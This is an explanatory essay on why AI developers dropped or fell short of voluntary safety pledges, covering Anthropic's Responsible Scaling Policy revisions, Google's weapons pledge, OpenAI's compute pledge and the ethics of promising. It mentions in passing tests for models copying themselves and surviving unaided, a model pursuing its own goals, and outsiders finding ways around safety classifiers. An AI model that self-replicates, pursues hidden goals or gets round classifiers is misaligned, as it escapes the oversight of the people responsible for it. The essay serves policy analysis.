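# Changed Circumstances and Efficient Breach as Grounds for Abandoning AI Safety Pledges

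## What is an AI safety pledge, and how can one end?

In September 2023 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk. Anthropic (2023) promised to stop scaling up its models, or to delay deploying them, whenever its ability to build more powerful systems outran its ability to follow the safety procedures it had set for them. It dropped that pause commitment in February 2026, arguing that some of its old promises made sense only if other companies matched them (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

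An AI safety pledge is a public statement by a developer that it will take, or refrain from, some action to limit the dangers of its AI systems. A pause commitment is one example. AI Lab Watch, a website that follows the safety conduct of AI companies, distinguishes such commitments from plans. A company can usefully explain what it expects to do in some situation without binding itself to do it. Anthropic draws the same distinction in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026, where it lists safety goals and adds that they "are not hard commitments". Missing one of those goals may embarrass Anthropic, but it would not break a promise.

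### The forms a pledge takes

The most elaborate pledges are frameworks that companies write for themselves. They rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that call for stronger safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic arranged its thresholds as AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe beyond what search engines and textbooks already allowed, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that test for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive unaided. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean harm that an AI model directly caused, on a scale of something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

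Each level had containment measures, which determined whether Anthropic could keep training a model, and deployment measures, which determined whether it could let anyone use it. Containment at ASL-3 required security that made criminals and other non-state attackers unlikely to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and that even a state could not defeat without significant expense. Before deployment, world-class experts had to try and fail to get help from the model that would significantly enable catastrophic misuse.

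The pause followed from a testing routine. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, and every three months besides. It set the tests to trip somewhat before the real danger point. If a test tripped and the next level's containment measures already existed, Anthropic would activate them and go on training. If they did not exist, it would stop and investigate:

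- If the test turned out to have been too cautious, the company would write new tests, amend the policy and resume.
- If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay halted until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and its executives would consider deleting them.

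A commitment of this kind places little burden on a developer while its safeguards keep pace with its models. Nearly all the burden comes when the safeguards fall behind, and developers with close competitors will feel it most. Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

Governments have also collected pledges. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first companies to give them to the White House, in July 2023, according to the official fact sheet archived by AGORA, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, had joined by September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).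 The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight terms, including internal and external adversarial testing, protection of unreleased model weights, ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images, and public reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do. The terms about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. None of the eight terms required a company to stop training or to withhold a model because it was too dangerous.

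At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 organisations made safety commitments, the text of which is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". In the extreme case, a signatory that could not bring the risks below those thresholds would not develop or deploy the model at all. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, as well as the Chinese company Zhipu and the French company Mistral, so on paper something like Anthropic's pause commitment became common to much of the industry. But each signatory set its own thresholds, with outside input, and a company that sets them high enough may never have to stop.

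A pledge can also be a single promise. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. (Compute is the computing power used to train and run models.) This promise proved no easier to check than a framework of many pages, even though it included a number. A source told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that OpenAI never settled how to calculate the share, so the team working on the problem could not tell whether the compute would be spread evenly over the four years or come as 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

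### How a pledge differs from a contract

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that nobody has to make a promise, but anyone who makes one is obliged to keep it. The promisor makes the promise, and the promisee is the party it is owed to. A contract is a promise, or an exchange of promises, that courts will enforce, and it normally settles several things that a safety pledge leaves open.

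The identity of the promisee, the party to whom a developer owes a public pledge, is contested. Anthropic called its 2023 policy "a public commitment" but named nobody who could hold the company to it. OpenAI announced its 20% compute pledge in a post that also advertised jobs. A researcher who took a job there because of the pledge would have relied on it, in the legal sense of acting on an expectation that OpenAI would perform, but the post gave her no claim to the computing power.

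A developer also makes its pledge without being promised anything in return. Courts in the English and American tradition readily enforce promises made in exchange for something. They are much more hesitant to enforce promises made for nothing, although they sometimes do so when someone has seriously relied on the promise. A developer may well benefit from its pledge through a better reputation, easier hiring or friendlier legislators, but it can only hope for these benefits because no counterparty agreed to provide them.

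A remedy is what the promisor must do or pay if it fails to perform. VentureBeat reported in *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* that the White House commitments "are not enforceable", and neither the Seoul text nor the 2023 RSP sets a penalty. The RSP had internal checks instead, with a designated member of staff reporting any shortfalls to the board each quarter. Anthropic's contracts with the firms that distribute its models had to bind those firms to the same or similar safety measures, but its own promise to the public stayed voluntary.

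The largest difference is the right to revise, since a party to a contract cannot normally change its terms alone. Anthropic's 2023 policy included an "Update Process" that let the board change the document after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's governing bodies, provided the company published the new text before the change took effect. The Seoul signatories likewise noted that their approaches "may evolve", and promised to publish their reasons for any changes. The White House commitments contain no such clause. OpenAI wrote that it expected its research priorities to change, but did not qualify its 20% commitment.

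Some readers think the RSP was never a promise, because Anthropic reserved the right to revise it. A promise that the promisor may cancel whenever it likes gives nobody any assurance. Williams and Freund think the pause commitment was always conditional, because the policy also contained an escape clause, a term stating when the promisor may depart from its promise. They also think, with good reason, that Anthropic let people believe the commitment was binding and did not correct them. As late as May 2025, Anthropic still described the RSP in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

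The 2023 text supports a middle reading. Anthropic said that it expected most updates to be incremental, that it would make course corrections as it learned more, and that it could imagine a substantial loosening in an extreme emergency. It also undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which it would have had little reason to promise if it did not mean the commitment. On this reading, the company kept the power to amend the pledge for certain kinds of reasons, and the Update Process settled only who had to approve a change and when the public would see it. An amendment that follows the procedure still needs a good reason, and what the developer still owes afterward depends greatly on what that reason is.

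### Five ways a pledge can end or fail

1. **Its own condition is met.** The companies that joined the White House commitments intended them to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, so a suitable statute would bring them to an end.
2. **The promisee waives it.** If a signatory of the Seoul commitments owed its framework to the British government, say, and officials there agreed to do without it, the signatory would be free of that duty. (The case is invented.)
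3. **Changed circumstances excuse it.** Anthropic argued in 2026 that it could not commit alone to the strongest safeguards, because a developer that paused while others pressed on might leave the world less safe.
4. **A weightier duty overrides it.** In the 2023 RSP Anthropic imagined a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and said that it might then loosen its own restrictions in order to help stop it.
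5. **The promisor simply breaks it.** Half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20% of the company's computing power.

A promise no longer binds the promisor once a condition for ending it is met, the promisee waives it, or the promisor has a valid excuse. Not performing it is then not a breach. An overriding duty leaves the promise binding, but the promisor sets it aside because something else matters more. In a plain breach, the promisor has no such justification.

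Real cases, including those on the list, are harder to sort than the list suggests. Anthropic's 2026 argument has the form of an excuse from changed circumstances, but in the same passage the company conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" and only looked likely. People who plead changed circumstances usually point to something that has already happened, while Anthropic pointed to a forecast. We cannot tell from the list whether a forecast can excuse anyone from a pledge.

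Anthropic wrote the emergency exception into its policy, so a developer that used it would be acting within its pledge, much as if a condition had been met. Without that clause, the same emergency would be a pure conflict of duties. Anthropic seems to have felt that it would owe something even when using the exception, since it promised to act only in consultation with governments and to present its case publicly as far as possible.

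OpenAI's compute pledge looks like the clearest breach, though it can be partly defended. The pledge's four years run to July 2027, and Kahn was writing in May 2024. OpenAI had also dedicated the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected other teams to contribute, so the team's own share does not settle whether OpenAI broke the pledge. These points would carry more weight if OpenAI had made them, but it did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. By then it had disbanded the team, and according to Kahn's sources, OpenAI's leaders had routinely turned down the team's requests for extra capacity. Tech Brew later relayed a New Yorker report that put the team's share at around 1% to 2%. On the public evidence, "broken" is the most likely label, though it rests mostly on anonymous sources.

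### What the promisor owes afterwards

Suppose a woman has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. If he hires movers and tells her not to bother, she owes him nothing. If a flood closes the only road, she will be sorry, but she has nothing to apologise for. If she stops on the way to help people injured in a car crash, she has done the right thing, but her friend still went without her help, so she owes him an explanation and perhaps help on Sunday. If she stayed in bed, she owes him an apology and help on Sunday. Breaking the promise did not end it, so if half the boxes are still in the old flat, she should go and move them.

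Similarly, if a developer deploys one model without the safeguards it promised, and has no excuse, its pledge still covers the next model. If changed circumstances have released the developer, the pledge no longer covers that model or any later one, and the developer does not have to make amends. It must still produce evidence of the change, because outsiders who cannot see the changed circumstances cannot otherwise tell whether it was excused or broke its word.

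The label also affects how to judge what Anthropic offered when it gave up the pause commitment. The company introduced regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger of its models, and a public roadmap of safety goals. Williams and Freund think these help to compensate for the change, though they add that both still rely largely on Anthropic's account of itself. If changed circumstances excused the company, it owed nobody the reports or the roadmap. If it set the pledge aside for a weightier duty, such as staying in the race in order to do safety research, they are a way of making amends, and it is fair to ask whether they are enough. If it broke the pledge, they are at most half of what it owes, because it has not apologized.

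A developer therefore has good reason to prefer some labels for ending a pledge over others. It cannot waive its own promise, and whether a condition written in advance has been met is a question of fact. If it claims that a more important duty overrode the pledge, it admits that it may owe something, and if it admits a breach, it owes the most. Changed circumstances are the only ground that a developer can assert by itself and that, if others accept it, leaves the developer owing nothing.

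## Which pledges have AI developers dropped, and what reasons did they give?

The best documented case is Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment. The company published the old promise, the new policy and a long explanation. Employees have also explained the change, though their explanations do not fully agree. Less is documented about Google's and OpenAI's departures from their own pledges, and in some disputes over testing promised to governments, it is unclear how much the companies had committed to.

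### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic amended its 2023 policy three times before replacing it, and each amendment kept the commitment to pause. The last amended version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), took effect in May 2025. By then, the term "AI Safety Level" referred to a set of safeguards and no longer to a model's grade. Four capability thresholds determined which set a model needed.

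Two of the thresholds concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed the lower one if it could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such a weapon. It crossed the higher one if it could substantially advance the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. The other two thresholds concerned AI research. A model crossed one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the other if it could dramatically speed up the scaling of AI.

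Anthropic required safeguards from ASL-3 at the lower thresholds. For the research threshold, it also promised an "affirmative case", a written argument that it had acceptably reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. At the higher thresholds, it expected to need ASL-4, with security that could stop a state from stealing a model's weights. It had not yet worked out ASL-4 in detail, but it promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

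Anthropic also said what it would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. It could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those were not enough, it would replace the model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need more than the temporary measures. A footnote allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

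In the same document, Anthropic described its safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", but nine months later it no longer believed this of the more demanding ones.

### What Anthropic removed, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the board approved it unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarizes a TIME article.

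Anthropic's main change was to remove its promise to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It also dropped its unconditional commitment to pause, the ASL-4 standards and the promise of an affirmative case. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks without explaining why.

Anthropic replaced the old requirements with a table that lists the safeguards it plans to adopt itself alongside those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. The gap between the two widens as models become more dangerous. For a model that could help an expert team create a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that any developer have security roughly at Security Level 4 on a scale devised by RAND, an American research institute. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as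 strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. The most advanced threshold covers models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. At that level, Anthropic promises security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development and systematic tests of how its models behave, but says it cannot guarantee the safety of such AI.

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, including classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous material) and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. It also kept its internal channel for reporting violations and a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its own procedures. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards and weakened only its commitment to adopt stronger ones later.

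Most of the additions concern disclosure. Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal models that pose significant additional risks. In each report, it must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the danger other developers already create, known as marginal risk, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model at the most advanced threshold and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions.

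Anthropic may revise the non-binding goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, but it says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it could not meet it. One goal was to become, by January 2027, at least as good at finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons classifiers as all the participants in its reward scheme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic, by its own assessment, met this goal in October 2026 with an automated system.

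An appendix still commits Anthropic to pausing in some cases, depending on its competitors. If Anthropic has a model at the most advanced threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument and that Anthropic's own safeguards are worse. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

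Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is the situation Anthropic described when it explained why it was giving up the old commitment. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

### Anthropic's reasons, in several versions

In the policy itself, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. Society faces the combined risk from all developers. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

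Anthropic gave a broader explanation when it announced the new policy. It had found that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

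Anthropic had also hoped that governments would help by the time models reached the higher thresholds. But it wrote that policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had made little progress at the federal level in the United States. It feared that some of the higher safeguards would be impossible without government help. It cited RAND's view that Security Level 5, meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". According to Williams and Freund, ASL-4 security in the old policy corresponded to one level below that. Anthropic considered defining its higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

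Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models, according to Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge That Was Supposedly the Whole Point*. He said that with AI advancing so fast, unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind had recently voiced similar concerns and suggested that no company could slow down alone unless regulators stepped in.

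Holden Karnofsky, who Williams and Freund say led the development of version 3.0, by contrast presents the change mainly as a correction of design flaws, though he speaks for himself and not for Anthropic. He does not think that today's systems pose a high risk of catastrophe, and he thinks the poor prospects for regulation were already known, so by his account neither prompted the revision.

Karnofsky thinks that a safety target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. The ASL-3 target of making models hard to misuse was both, and people across the company worked to meet it. But he saw no plausible way to meet the ASL-4 target in time except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make small improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply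 soon.

Karnofsky also worried about the company's risk assessments. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would require a very damaging pause, so there was enormous pressure to find that the model had not. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure and wanted to remove it.

These accounts overlap. A policy that ignored competitors might be badly designed for that reason, and Karnofsky agrees that Anthropic should not commit to slowing down while others refuse to. But in the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, while Karnofsky denies that the race to build powerful AI is currently a coordination problem. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity.

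The accounts also differ on what changed, and when. Anthropic's announcement describes a reasonable plan that ran into ambiguous tests and an unhelpful political climate. Karnofsky thinks unilateral commitments to pause were never a good idea, and he began pushing for the new policy in February 2025. Three months later, Anthropic restated the old commitment in version 2.2. The date matters for any claim of changed circumstances, because a company can discover a flaw that was there from the start without its circumstances having changed.

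Some outsiders suspected another motive. Futurism drew attention to the timing, because Trump administration officials had reportedly threatened to end Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Futurism offers no other evidence of a link, and Karnofsky's year of lobbying for the change makes one less likely.

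Nine months after the change, Amodei gave another set of reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology has great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds in parentheses that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, it would stop. This resembles the old commitment, but without the thresholds and testing routine that had given outsiders some way to tell when it was time to stop.

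Anthropic then slowed down voluntarily. It paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next one from November to January, a delay of six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the delay a precaution, not a response to any particular danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was facing mounting criticism from the AI safety community at the time, and that its shares jumped on the news. The delay is far shorter than the years Karnofsky feared the old policy might require.

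### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. This pledge applied from the first day regardless of how capable the technology became, unlike Anthropic's pause commitment.

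Google removed the list in February 2025. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the new principles on the company's blog. They described a global competition for AI leadership within an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape, and argued that democracies should lead. They wrote that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. Google replaced the list with a promise of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

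Google and Anthropic both cited competition. Anthropic worried about other developers with weaker safeguards, whereas Manyika and Hassabis were writing about competition between countries.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI did not formally withdraw its compute pledge, and the evidence that it fell short comes mainly from Kahn's anonymous sources. A public statement by Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever and resigned in May 2024, supports part of their account. He wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and had found it harder and harder to do its research, but he did not say what share of OpenAI's computing power the team had received. OpenAI gave Kahn no reason for any shortfall.

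### Testing and reporting promised to governments

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced that leading developers had agreed to let governments test new models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Meta had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected that companies could not go through a separate process in every country. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called testing before release a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Neither man announced that his company was dropping a pledge. The companies had accepted the general aim at Bletchley without settling which models they would hand over, to whom, or how long before release.

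Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card, a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests, some weeks later. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments over the delay. Google, which had called the March version experimental, maintained that it was honouring its commitments. It did not claim that anything had released it from them.

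Anthropic dropped one reporting promise almost unnoticed. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to notify a relevant part of the US government whenever a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2. Version 3.0 omits this promise, and Anthropic did not mention the omission in its announcement. The company handles its legal duties in a separate compliance framework, so it may still report much of the same information, but it no longer promises to do so in the policy.

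### The reasons, sorted

The table lists some departures more than once because the developers gave several reasons for them. It puts Karnofsky's complaint about the policy's design under "evidence" because he presents the flaws as something Anthropic learned by running the policy.

| Reason | Who gave it | What they argued |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Anthropic, Kaplan | A developer that pauses alone may leave the most careless companies to set the pace. |
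| | Google | Countries are competing for leadership in AI. |
| Evidence | Anthropic | Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. |
| | Karnofsky | Experience showed that the old policy set unachievable goals and put pressure on risk assessments. |
| Cost or infeasibility | Anthropic, Karnofsky | One company could not meet the highest security requirements alone, or not without a very long pause. |
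| | Clegg, Clark | Testing before release is hard to arrange, especially in many countries at once. |
| Politics | Anthropic | Governments had turned toward growth and away from regulating AI for safety. |
| | Google | Democracies should lead in AI and use it to support national security. |
| No reason given | OpenAI | It did not explain the reported shortfall in computing power. |
| | Anthropic | It did not explain why it dropped the promise to notify the US government, or why it removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks. |

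## To whom is a public pledge owed, and who can waive it?

Anthropic's board approved the end of the pause commitment, but the board acts for the promisor, and ordinarily only the promisee can waive a promise. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick treated this rule as common sense in *Methods of Ethics*. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's explanation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), is that a promise gives the promisee a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over what the promisor does in one particular matter. If the promisor could release itself, the promisee would have no such authority.

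It is hard to say who can waive a pledge that a company makes to the world. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, in *On Promises*, distinguished three ways of speaking about the future. Someone who sincerely states an intention may later change his mind without blame. Someone who shows that he is resolved to keep his word has a duty to do so, but nobody else has a right to demand it. Another person gains that right only if the speaker shows that he means to confer it and the other person accepts. Until the other person accepts, the speaker may take the promise back.

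Grotius counted an earlier request for a promise as acceptance of it. Governments sought the White House and Seoul commitments, so those governments have a fair moral claim to them. The claim to Anthropic's RSP is less clear. Karnofsky and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed the idea and pitched it to companies, but neither acted for the public. The policy may therefore belong to Grotius's middle category, in which Anthropic had a duty but nobody held the matching right, so nobody could waive it.

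### The possible promisees

The people a catastrophe would harm have the most at stake. If Anthropic made its "public commitment" to anyone, it made it to them. Most of them have probably never heard of the policy and did nothing differently because of it. They also can't consent to a change, because nobody can poll everyone an engineered pandemic might kill, and one person can't waive what Anthropic owes another.

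Governments may have relied on the pledge, and they can consent to dropping it because officials speak for them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, argued that Anthropic and its staff presented the commitments as firm while arguing for voluntary measures, when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that the aim had been to make such regulation more likely by showing that the rules worked at companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, a government can waive only what Anthropic owes to it or its own citizens, and people in other countries could also be harmed.

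Employees have a more personal claim. Ó hÉigeartaigh said Anthropic had used the commitments to recruit people who worried about safety. Thomas agreed that the RSP "definitely played some role", though he thought talk of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. A company can easily ask its employees to consent, and those who object can resign. But each employee can waive only their own claim, and those who own shares have a financial reason to agree.

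Investors have the same reason, and it is less clear that they relied on the pledge. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it plausible that Anthropic had used the commitments to attract safety-conscious investors, but he could not confirm it. Thomas declined to discuss fundraising, except to check that Ó hÉigeartaigh did not mean the Series A, an early investment round well before the RSP existed. Customers have an even weaker claim. They might prefer a careful supplier, but the immediate effect of a pause would be to keep a better product from them.

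Rival developers were also part of the audience, since Anthropic hoped they would copy the policy. A rival that held back a model because it trusted Anthropic to do the same would have a serious complaint, but it would be hard to name a rival that did this. Rivals could consent to a waiver, but two developers could then release each other from their pledges and go back to racing, putting at risk people who had not consented.

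Several of the parties who could grant a release would therefore profit from it. In *Promises without release*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2015) gives a reason to doubt that their permission would be enough. He imagines promising an employee that he will fire them if they are inexcusably late for another meeting with upper management. The promise would be pointless if the employee could waive it after being late again, so Pruss explores the idea that the promisee cannot release the promisor from some promises. A pause commitment similarly has to hold when customers want the next model and investors want the revenue, so it would be worth little if they could waive it.

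### The dispute over the RSP

If the RSP was only a statement of intention, nobody needed to release Anthropic from it. Sidgwick illustrates the difference between an intention and a pledge with a man who gives up alcohol for a year and drinks after a week. People would laugh at his inconsistency if he had only announced his intention, but they would call him untrustworthy if he had pledged himself, because he had deliberately led them to expect that he would abstain. David Owens (2016) writes in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations* that a promisor conveys that it is undertaking an obligation by the very act of speaking.

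Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself bound so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. Some also told him that Anthropic was aiming to secure its models against state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not reach that level of security.

Karnofsky replies that he always expected the policy to change, perhaps beyond recognition, as some of his other projects had. He adds that revising it took a year of hard work, so Anthropic could hardly change it at will. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky's own account has been consistent. But Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, so his expectations are weak evidence of what the company meant by them. He also wishes the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a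 unilateral commitment.

One exchange has received more attention than it deserves. A critic had complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Habryka cites this as an example of Anthropic's staff brushing off doubts about the commitment. Hubinger says he meant only that the text stated the conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them. His account fits the complaint he was answering. Thomas also thinks the quotation is a bad example, although he expects that employees did use the RSP to dismiss critics.

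Thomas's concession is better evidence. He says that much of the first policy's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they proved to be. He calls this poor judgment and includes himself among those who acted poorly.

For cases like this, Sidgwick proposes asking what an ordinary person would have expected in the circumstances. A party who departs from the common understanding of its words without saying so should bear any resulting loss. He makes more allowance for an oath of office, because the person taking it cannot choose the wording and members of the community may read it more or less strictly. Anthropic wrote its own policy and chose to call the pause a commitment when it could have called it a current plan, so it should answer for what most readers took "commitment" to mean.

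### Does it matter who relied on it?

Some commenters on LessWrong said that people had made career decisions based on the pause commitment. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in this, but was surprised to have seen so few specifics about who promised what and who made important plans because of it. How much such reliance matters depends on why breaking a promise is wrong.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson held that a promise invites the promisee to rely on it, and that the promisor wrongs the promisee by breaking it only if the promisee suffers some loss. On her view, Karnofsky's request for names and details goes to the heart of the matter. T. M. Scanlon's account asks for less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* reproduce his Principle F, which applies under these conditions:

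- The promisor deliberately leads someone to expect an action.
- The promisor knows that the other person wants to be assured of it, and acts in order to give that assurance.
- Both of them know all this about each other.

The promisor must then perform, unless the promisee consents or there is a special justification for not performing.

Scanlon's example of the guilty secret shows why the promisee need not have changed any plans. In the version in Pomona College's course notes for *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023), a man asks someone to promise not to repeat an embarrassing story about him. He would have done nothing differently without the promise, but he now has the assurance he wanted. Habryka's conversations fit this pattern quite well. He asked because he suspected Anthropic had already gone back on an earlier promise, and by his account employees told him he should hold the company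 to this one.

It is less certain that these employees could commit Anthropic. Grotius thought a ruler must honour what an ambassador promises under public credentials, even if the ambassador has exceeded his private instructions. A researcher talking at a party has no such credentials. But Habryka says the people he spoke to had helped draft the RSP, and a listener would reasonably assume they knew what it meant.

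Scanlon's theory also implies that a promise nobody believes creates no obligation, because it creates no assurance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever placed the faintest credence in the RSP. By Scanlon's reasoning, Anthropic owed him nothing, and a company that broke enough pledges would eventually owe nothing to anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that ordinary morality and contract law both reject this, and they seem right to do so.

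On Scanlon's account, what a promisor owes under a pledge with an amendment clause depends on what it led each person to expect. Someone who had read only the policy could expect Anthropic to pause unless the board had openly changed the rule. A recruit whose future colleagues had told him that the company had bound itself to keep the pledge even if it later wanted to drop it could expect more. Anthropic may therefore owe different things to different people under the same document.

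### When nobody can grant release

Sidgwick thought that if circumstances change so much that keeping a promise would have quite different effects from those the parties foresaw, the promisee ought to release the promisor. If the promisee refuses, some people think the promisor must perform anyway, while others think a large enough change ends the obligation. When the promisee is dead or out of reach, most people would want the promisor to do what it sincerely believes the promisee would have wanted. Sidgwick warned that this makes the duty very vague, since it is hard to tell from someone's wishes in one situation what they would have wanted in another.

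The public is similarly out of reach, and Anthropic defends itself in the way Sidgwick describes, by arguing that people wanted safety and that a lone pause would no longer provide it. But Sidgwick also says that a promisor commits itself to particular means, and is not normally released by deciding that they no longer serve the promisee's end. The promisor may guess at the promisee's wishes only if circumstances have changed materially and the parties cannot revise the promise. Even then, it should look for evidence of those wishes. Karnofsky collected private comments on drafts of the new policy. Publishing a draft would have reached more of the people concerned, and their answers, though no substitute for consent, would have been better evidence than the company's guess.

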